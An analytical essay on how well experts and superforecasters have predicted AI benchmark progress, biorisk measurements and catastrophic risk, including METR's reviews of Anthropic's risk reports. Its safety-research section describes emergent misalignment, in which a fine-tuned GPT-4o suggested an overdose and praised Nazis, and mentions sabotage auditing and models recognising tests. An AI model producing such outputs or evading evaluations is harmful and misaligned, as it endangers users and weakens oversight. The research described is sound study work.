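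Steinhardt also examined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants had forecast AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for 2024. The 2024 results weren't in yet, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast instead. If a 95th percentile is well calibrated, the result has a 5% chance of being above it. Based on the Metaculus forecast, the chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. For Steinhardt's own MATH forecast, the chance was 7%. His median was almost the same as the experts', but his 95th percentile was a score of 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. He credits this difference to practice at calibration, and says that most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

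The superforecasters did slightly better on the final results. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave the actual scores average probabilities of 9.3% for MATH and 7.2% for MMLU. A 90% range leaves 5% above its top, so both results would fall just inside a range with those probabilities. But a few people who gave a large probability can raise the average even if many gave almost none, so the averages don't show how many individual ranges contained the results.

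Steinhardt thinks the experts did better than he had expected partly because they were making formal, numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy, whereas his earlier impression came from hallway conversations. That is plausible, but the two years involved different people as well as different methods, and the second year had only two questions.

### Larger sets of questions

Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament it had commissioned. For each question, it recorded the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the result fell. Across all questions, these percentiles were consistent with an even spread, as good calibration requires. This was partly because the crowd's errors offset each other, since it underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers.

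The ranges in this analysis also appear to have been too narrow. When the crowd's forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. But crowd distributions usually include the disagreement between people as well as each person's uncertainty, so a crowd can be well calibrated even if most of its members are overconfident.

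In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers gave the years by which each of 32 tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that by 2023 the experts had been wrong only once at the 90% level: they had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because a 90% date can fail only once it has passed. A date of 2040 could not yet have failed in 2023, so a single error doesn't mean the other 31 forecasts were right.

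Even determining which tasks AI could already do was hard. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) estimated that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

### Hit rates for 2025

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the closest counterpart to the classic studies. Respondents could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how often those ranges contained the actual result.

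| Question | Ranges | Hit rate (80% is ideal) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public attention to AI | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 111 | 57.7% |

The hit rate was 77% over all 906 ranges and 81% over the five benchmarks. If these ranges had been as narrow as the worst ones in Soll and Klayman's experiments, about 39% would have contained the truth. On this evidence, people who follow AI closely are much less overconfident than people usually are, at least when forecasting one year ahead.

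The hit rates may not be representative, because giving a range was optional and only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. People who choose to give a range may be better at it, whereas a classic experiment requires everyone to give one. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the hit rate for that question may still be based on the lower figure.

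The median forecasts were also unusually accurate that year, which makes narrow ranges look better than they are. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exact. When a result falls in the middle of everyone's guesses, the hit rate is normally about as high as the ranges allow, by the same logic as Carlini's test, yet almost a quarter of the ranges missed. Some of those misses came from people who answered before OpenAI's o3 raised the starting score, so they may reflect old information more than overconfidence. The RE-Bench result was similarly favourable, and the ranges contained it more often than they needed to.

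The hit rate was much lower for revenue, where the median forecast was about half the true figure. The survey's outdated starting figure contributed to this error, but a well-calibrated forecaster has to allow for the chance that her information is wrong.

Skilled forecasters can still give narrow ranges. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, as measured by METR. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. A month later, she already thought this was much too low, as she explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and she now guessed that the task length would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could still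 measure it.

METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had few tasks long enough to distinguish strong models. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the high end of the equivalent 60% range would be about three times the low end, compared with 2.7 times in Cotra's 60% range. Her range for an unknown model almost a year away was therefore slightly narrower than measurement error alone would justify for a model METR had just tested. The measurements were less noisy when she made her forecast, so she had to foresee problems with the test as well as progress in AI.

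### One advance, many misses

The questions in Alpert and Raiffa's study were largely unrelated, so a student who overestimated egg production had no particular reason to overestimate car imports too. But Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with those on the survey's other AI benchmarks, perhaps because all of them reflect one general ability. Someone who overestimates one of these scores may therefore overestimate the others.

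Both of Steinhardt's results for 2023 depended on GPT-4, which set the MMLU record and, in a version with extra training in mathematics, the MATH record. A forecaster who didn't expect so strong a model would have been too low on both. The same can happen with forecasts for different years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2's score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard passed the LEAP experts' median forecast for 2026 and matched their forecast for the end of 2030.

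How much a run of misses can prove depends on how strongly a forecaster's errors correlate. Even if she is perfectly calibrated and gives 90% ranges for five benchmarks, her chance of missing all five depends on that correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all five ranges miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 320 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

These figures assume that the errors follow bell curves. Five misses are overwhelming evidence against her if the questions are independent, but if all five depend on whether one company has a breakthrough, she may just have been unlucky. Two misses, as on MATH and MMLU in 2022, would happen by chance between one time in 100 and one time in 10.

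If misses have a correlation of 0.5 across benchmarks, a hundred benchmarks measure a forecaster's hit rate no more precisely than two independent questions would. Adding more people doesn't solve this, because everyone's range for a question is checked against the same result. The AI Digest survey has 906 ranges but only seven results, five of them benchmark scores from the same year, so its good hit rates could be partly luck, just as a run of misses could be.

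Of these sources, only the AI Digest survey reports how many individual ranges contained the true value, as the classic studies do, but it lacks their variety of unrelated questions. Steinhardt's and Open Philanthropy's results mostly concern crowds, and LEAP's published results are mainly medians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. There is good evidence that Carlini's readers and the crowd that forecast MATH and MMLU in 2021 were overconfident about AI, but nobody has yet shown that ranges for AI are generally as narrow as those for egg production.

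Better evidence would come from ranges that the same people give over several years, on subjects that don't all depend on the next model, such as chip prices, company revenue and the number of people who use AI at work. Carlini's questions cover company valuations and household robots as well as test scores, and the first answers are due in 2027.

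## How well do people predict hazards that can be measured?

Forecasts of harm are harder to score than forecasts of test results. For example, forecasters who predicted OpenAI's risk levels were predicting the company's own classifications. But researchers can measure some parts of a hazard, such as how well a model answers questions about failed virus experiments, or whether it helps untrained people do laboratory work. In two studies, experts and superforecasters predicted measurements like these. They underestimated AI in the first study and overestimated it in the second.

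### A written test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed it, gave parts of the test to three dozen leading experts, who scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most of them expected it to happen after 2030. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

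A median date after 2030 still leaves some chance of an early success. Suppose a forecaster's median is six years away, and she thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't arrived already. She then gives it about a 6% chance of arriving in the first six months. Most of the 68 respondents missed, but their misses all concern one event, so they are not independent evidence of how well people forecast.

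Williams and colleagues measured the virologist teams' performance only after the survey, so some respondents may have overestimated the virologists rather than underestimated the AI. The survey covered 13 AI capabilities, most of which the experts expected between 2030 and 2040. AI has probably reached a second of these, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Both capabilities are measured with written tests, which makes them the easiest to check, so the forecasts for the others may prove more accurate.

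### A trial in a laboratory

A written test measures what a model knows, but the danger also depends on what people can do with its help. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to the steps in building a virus. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models with their safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

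Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict both shares before the trial's results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table also includes the rates that the trial's designers assumed when they chose its size. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report those rates and the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

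| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Luck is very unlikely to explain the forecasting error for the group with AI, in which four people completed the tasks. If the true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer successes would occur about once in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen about 0.4% of the time. Dropouts don't explain the error either, because 64 people in this group attended nearly all the sessions, and four out of 64 is still only 6%.

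The forecasts for the group without AI were more accurate. The superforecasters predicted 8%, which was about right. The overall median forecast of 12% was higher than the result, but if the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would still succeed about 9% of the time.

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate forecasts. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The clearest difference was the virologists' higher forecast for people with AI, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The researchers call this order robust, which seems too strong for forecasts of a single trial.

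The virologists also look more accurate when judged on how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success. Their median forecasts imply a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial and estimated a factor of 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. The virologists may therefore have overestimated the novices' own ability more than the help AI gave them.

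For the three core tasks together, the trial was too small to measure this factor well. The 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes both a large drop in success and the doubling that the superforecasters expected. The change in percentage points is better measured because few people in either group succeeded. AI probably changed the success rate by between minus 10 and plus 7 points. The median forecast implied a gain of 15 points among all forecasters and 8 among the superforecasters. Both were too high, though the superforecasters' median was only one point above the range.

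The trial was too small because its designers, Hong and colleagues, had also misjudged the success rates. If 18.8% of people had succeeded without AI and 40.4% with it, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they actually saw without AI, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success was only 36%. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but the tasks were still much harder than they expected.

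### Why the forecasts for the trial were too high

Someone who gives a novice a 65% chance on each of the three core tasks, and treats the tasks as independent, should expect 27% of novices to complete all three. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of the people with AI completed one task, while 18% and 16% completed the other two. The task that 69% completed was easier than the designers had expected, so they hadn't been too optimistic about every task.

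Forecasters may also have inferred too much from written tests. By the time of the second survey, o3 had already matched the top virologists. A post by one of the trial's authors on the website of METR (2026) says the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. Two other measurements point to the same gap:

- In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the tasks were all on a computer.
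- On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times. The novices beat the experts' 22% but got much less out of the AI than it could do alone, although part of this difference may come from the novices having used older models.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the AI's mistakes contributed to the poor results, so a lack of practical skill doesn't fully explain them. They reanalysed one task in which participants first had to choose materials and a method, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several items, including the right ones. According to laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and the right method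 in their final attempt.

Twelve people completed this task, which is 21% of all 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly, so the hands-on part may have been a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Those 29 may also have been more skilled in general, in which case 41% overestimates how many of the other 27 would have completed the task if they had chosen correctly.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Forecasts that were much too high for mid-2025 models could be more accurate for newer ones.

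Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Estimates of outbreak risk after the result

In their first survey, Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or in an attack, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing one another's forecasts.

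Of these 65 people, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates became less spread out. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Either piece of information could have had these effects. A forecaster could have lowered her estimate of the risk because she had expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI and learned that 5% did, or because her estimate was 1% and she saw that most others were far lower. Everyone received both pieces of information, so no group shows the effect of either one alone.

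An experiment could separate the effects of seeing the trial's result and seeing the other forecasts by randomly assigning forecasters to see one, the other, both or neither. The group that saw neither would show how much estimates drift over three months without either, because of the news or because people rarely give the same tiny probability twice.

In the survey, 26 people lowered their estimates and 9 raised them. If people had simply moved toward the median, these numbers would have been about equal. A split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if both directions were equally likely. So the trial's result, or some other news from those three months, probably lowered some estimates. The narrower spread isn't similar evidence, because seeing the other forecasts could have been enough to produce it.

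The median risk estimate fell by only a third, although the forecast for novices with AI had been five times too high. One reason may be that the forecasters didn't think an outbreak depended mainly on novices' laboratory skills. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median risk estimate rose only to 0.7%. Many had also given such low initial estimates that they had little reason to change them.

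People may not revise their estimates in the way they say they would. In the earlier study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, but 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. After AI did so, the median in Parry and colleagues' first survey was again 0.3%. Different people answered, and many more of them were superforecasters. Some may also have expected safeguards to contain the danger. In a similar scenario, the experts in the earlier study had lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, assuming that AI companies blocked attempts to bypass their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

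The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. After learning the first result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of people using AI would succeed in 2026, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the only result within that range is exactly five successes. Even if the true rate were 7%, a new trial would produce that result only about 18% of the time.

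This range shows how far the forecasters agreed with each other, and individual forecasters may have been much less certain than it suggests. But they seem to have moved their forecasts almost all the way to the result of one small trial with models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues later reported that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes, which is a reason to expect more than 7%.

### Surprises in safety research

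In both biology studies, somebody had already decided what to measure. Safety researchers also discover hazards that hardly anyone had thought to ask about.

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. The researchers called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

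Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the announcement quoted by Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, some people on Twitter said they would have expected the finding. *On Emergent Misalignment* describes how Evans replied by pointing to the survey. Answers people give beforehand are much better evidence of what they expected than their memories after they learn the result.

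The survey doesn't measure how wrong the researchers were, though, because someone who rated a result "very surprising" could have given it a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. Detailed results are also more surprising than general ones, so a researcher might have thought it quite likely that the training would make the model worse in other ways and still have been astonished that it praised Hitler. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

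His team hadn't predicted it either. Evans said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that they had been studying whether models can describe their own behavior. A model trained on the insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. Betley wondered whether this was true, tried some unrelated questions and got the shocking answers. Until then, nobody on the team had a reason to estimate how likely the result was.

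Emergent misalignment became famous partly because it was surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how often safety researchers are surprised. That would require recording predictions before each of a series of experiments, including the dull ones. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) made a small start. Three or four researchers predicted the main results of each of six experiments, and they were often wrong, even though the person running the experiment was always among them.

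The size of a known hazard can still be hard to predict. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the questions that most often produced them, but 6% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Evans recalled on AXRP that the 20% figure rose to something like 60% with the newer GPT-4.1. An estimate based on GPT-4o would therefore have been far too low for GPT-4.1.

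*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict if training a particular model on particular data would clearly increase a failure such as deception or flattery. On a version of the test where guessing would be right 50% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

A more structured method did better. An AI first rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behavior. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how often that failure had appeared in other models and how prone the model already was to it. The method had an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. The failures appeared in about 22% of cases, so always predicting 22% would have given a Brier score of 0.172.

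These forecasters were AIs, and people might do better or worse. But the result shows that some of these failures can be predicted before training, and that a capable forecaster who is simply asked for a probability can miss much of the available evidence. Past frequencies could not have helped predict the first case of emergent misalignment, because there were no earlier cases to count.

### How often chatbots go wrong

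False answers from chatbots are a measurable hazard that ordinary users face every day. Users' estimates of how often these occur can be accurate on average. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with school mathematics, people expected ChatGPT to get 20% of the questions wrong, and it got 18% wrong.

That accuracy may have been partly luck. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people also seem to have expected roughly 20% of the answers to be wrong, judging by how far their confidence exceeded the models' accuracy, but 45% to 50% were wrong. If people expect about the same error rate from every chatbot, their estimates will be right for some and badly wrong for others.

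Harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice, are probably rarer than false ones in ordinary use, which makes their rate harder to learn from experience. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, a user has an 82% chance of getting none in 200 conversations. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 98%. Most users would therefore get no harmful answers from either chatbot, although one gives them ten times as often. A user who did get a harmful answer might not recognize it, since people often fail to notice when an answer is wrong.

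## Can estimates of catastrophic AI risk be checked?

Researchers can measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers by counting them across many conversations. They have far less data on the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because each year adds only one observation.

The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Suppose a reader treats these as rival estimates of a constant annual risk and starts out thinking them equally likely to be right. Years without such an epidemic would change the reader's view as follows.

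| Years without an epidemic | Chance of this at 0.3% a year | Chance of this at 1.5% a year | Her belief that 0.3% is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 53% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 65% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 77% |
| 200 | 55% | 5% | 92% |

Suppose someone wants to know whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. Ten years without one would give her almost no evidence either way. After about 200 years without one, she could reject the higher estimate at the usual 5% level, but even if the lower estimate is right, there is a 45% chance of at least one epidemic in that time. To pick the right estimate 95% of the time, whichever it is, she would need to count epidemics for about 600 years, then choose 0.3% if there were four or fewer and 1.5% if there were more.

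The risk wouldn't stay constant nearly long enough to check an estimate of it, because AI models change within months and governments would respond to the first epidemic. If the event is human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

The Brier score can't quickly separate the two estimates either. In a year without an epidemic, the forecaster who said 0.3% scores 0.000009 and the one who said 1.5% scores 0.000225. In a year with one, they score 0.994 and 0.970. A single ordinary question about a benchmark would usually affect their averages more than the difference between their scores on this question.

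A near deadline makes an estimate easier to check only if the probability is high and clearly stated. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. If he meant 10%, he thought neither was likely, so six months without either would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

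When forecasters can't be scored, they can still give reasons for their numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, argues that the usual reasons, similar past cases or a reliable theory, are missing for extinction caused by AI. By contrast, car insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can combine past asteroid impacts with physics. The essay concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI extinction, although it supports forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises the expert panel LEAP.

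This is a good argument against trusting any particular number. But a government that does nothing is also making a judgment, that the risk is low enough to ignore. The argument is weaker for some catastrophes than others. For bioterrorism, past terrorist attacks and natural epidemics provide at least a starting point for estimating the risk.

### Track records on short-term questions

One indirect check is to see whose forecasts of nearer events have been right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly an attempt to do this. Its participants disagreed widely about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

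Superforecasters and experts could each claim the better record, because superforecasters had earned their title in earlier tournaments and experts came closer on AI benchmarks. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

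The result is evidence against a strong link between accuracy and either optimism or pessimism, but the study could easily have missed a weak one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions. If luck explained half of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to be significant.

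A more basic problem is that the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions. If two forecasters both expect a model to score 60% on a mathematics test next year, the result can't show which of them is right about extinction, even if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 0.1%.

The questions may also have favored forecasters who never expect anything unusual. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which is partly why individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that nothing changes. Forecasters with this habit would keep scoring well until a catastrophe happened, and they would fail to predict it.

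The tournament's results so far don't establish whether the experts' or the superforecasters' risk estimates are better, which is different from showing that they are equally good. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts, but the question is about AI's abilities, not its dangers.

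The institute also looked at how well people predicted one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. Their accuracy may reflect good judgment, but someone with typical views can also predict well by assuming that others agree with her.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks too. They may have had good reasons to think civilization is fragile. But some of the disagreement about AI may come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general, or from people meaning different things by a small percentage.

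### Estimates that change with the wording

If someone gives very different probabilities for the same event when the wording changes, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave them examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

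The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. People who use percentages mostly deal with numbers between 1 and 99, and may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". A list of rare events could lead people to pick a number close to those on the list. An experiment could separate the two effects by asking four groups for estimates, two in percentages and two in odds, with one group in each pair seeing the examples.

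Specialists may be less susceptible to this effect. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting under the institute's announcement, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If it were 1,000 times smaller for experts, it would still lower their 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 25,000.

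Until someone runs that test on experts, it is safer to compare groups that answered in the same format than to rely on their percentages. The public's 5% is especially weak evidence of what people believe, because similar people also gave 1 in 15 million.

Making a vague question scorable can create a different problem. LEAP's organizers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. These forecasts could be scored because the panel's votes can be counted. But the organizers then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen, although the question had asked about a share of votes.

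A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the error, and the writer titotal worked out its consequences. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. She should then expect an average share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, which is also her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule. If she answered 23% with the same view of the panel, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

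Nobody can work out from the published 23% how likely panelists thought rapid progress was, because they didn't say how reliable they thought the panel would be. At least one superforecaster also admitted answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. The organizers corrected their report but defended the indirect question, saying it lets them reward accuracy. titotal agreed that the mistake affected only one of 18 questions. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

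### Breaking a risk into steps

Instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophe in one go, a researcher can estimate each step that leads to it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for epidemics started by one person or a very small group. His model has six parts:

- how many people have a given level of training and enough money
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
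- how many would get past the police and other obstacles
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to become an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

The model turns a test result into a risk estimate by changing some of these numbers. In Righetti's main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. In this scenario, AI also helps them write attack plans that experts rate as satisfactory. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows median estimates before any new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

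| Estimate | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The similar medians are weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. Righetti acknowledges that this gave them more information but also anchored them to his numbers. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap, so at least one range in each such pair must miss the true value.

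Breaking the risk into steps shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the reviewers' baseline estimates, the high end of the range was about ten times the low end for the number of people who could make a virus, about 100 times for the chance of an epidemic, and closer to 1,000 times for expected deaths.

The number of people who would try is the hardest part to estimate. Past attempts with chemical, biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. If people tried to start epidemics as often as Americans try to kill their president, the figure would be 0.1. Forecasters' survey answers for science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100, and Righetti suspects that some misread the question. Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told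 him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

The laboratory step, by contrast, can be tested. Active Site's trial suggests that mid-2025 models produced less than the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario, but the comparison is inexact because the trial used different participants and tasks.

Even good measurements of one step may hardly narrow the final range. Suppose the laboratory success rate could be three times higher or lower than the best guess, and the number of attempts ten times higher or lower. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the product of the two quantities could be about 13 times higher or lower than its best guess. A laboratory trial that measured the success rate perfectly would reduce that factor only from 13 to ten, because the number of attempts would still be uncertain.

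The steps also affect each other. Someone with a 20% chance of making a virus has more reason to try than someone with a 1% chance. Righetti therefore assumed that AI would double the number of attempts per graduate, and also double the share of trained biologists who could succeed. If only the graduates' laboratory success rose, even to 10%, his model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Capability tests can't show whether he was right about the number of attempts, but a critic can change that number and see how the model's results change.

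### Outside review

Outsiders can also examine the reasoning behind a risk estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger that the company's models might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, called misalignment. It bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways these claims could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

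METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

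That last doubt makes their agreement much weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that METR would agree with a "low" rating 95% of the time when it is correct. If she thinks METR would also agree 60% of the time when the risk is high, its agreement should lower her estimate only to about 7%. If she thinks METR would wrongly agree only 10% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but in general a reassuring review is stronger evidence when the reviewer is more likely to notice a problem.

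The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their main reason for agreeing will also become less convincing as models improve, so a "low" rating from July 2026 is weak evidence about later models.

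A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and had much better access, because the company shared extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are useful because people can check whether they have been crossed before any disaster happens. But they leave room for dispute, and the August report had changed the threshold for automated research.

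Reviewers can also find that the evidence doesn't support a risk rating, even if they don't know the true risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low", and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

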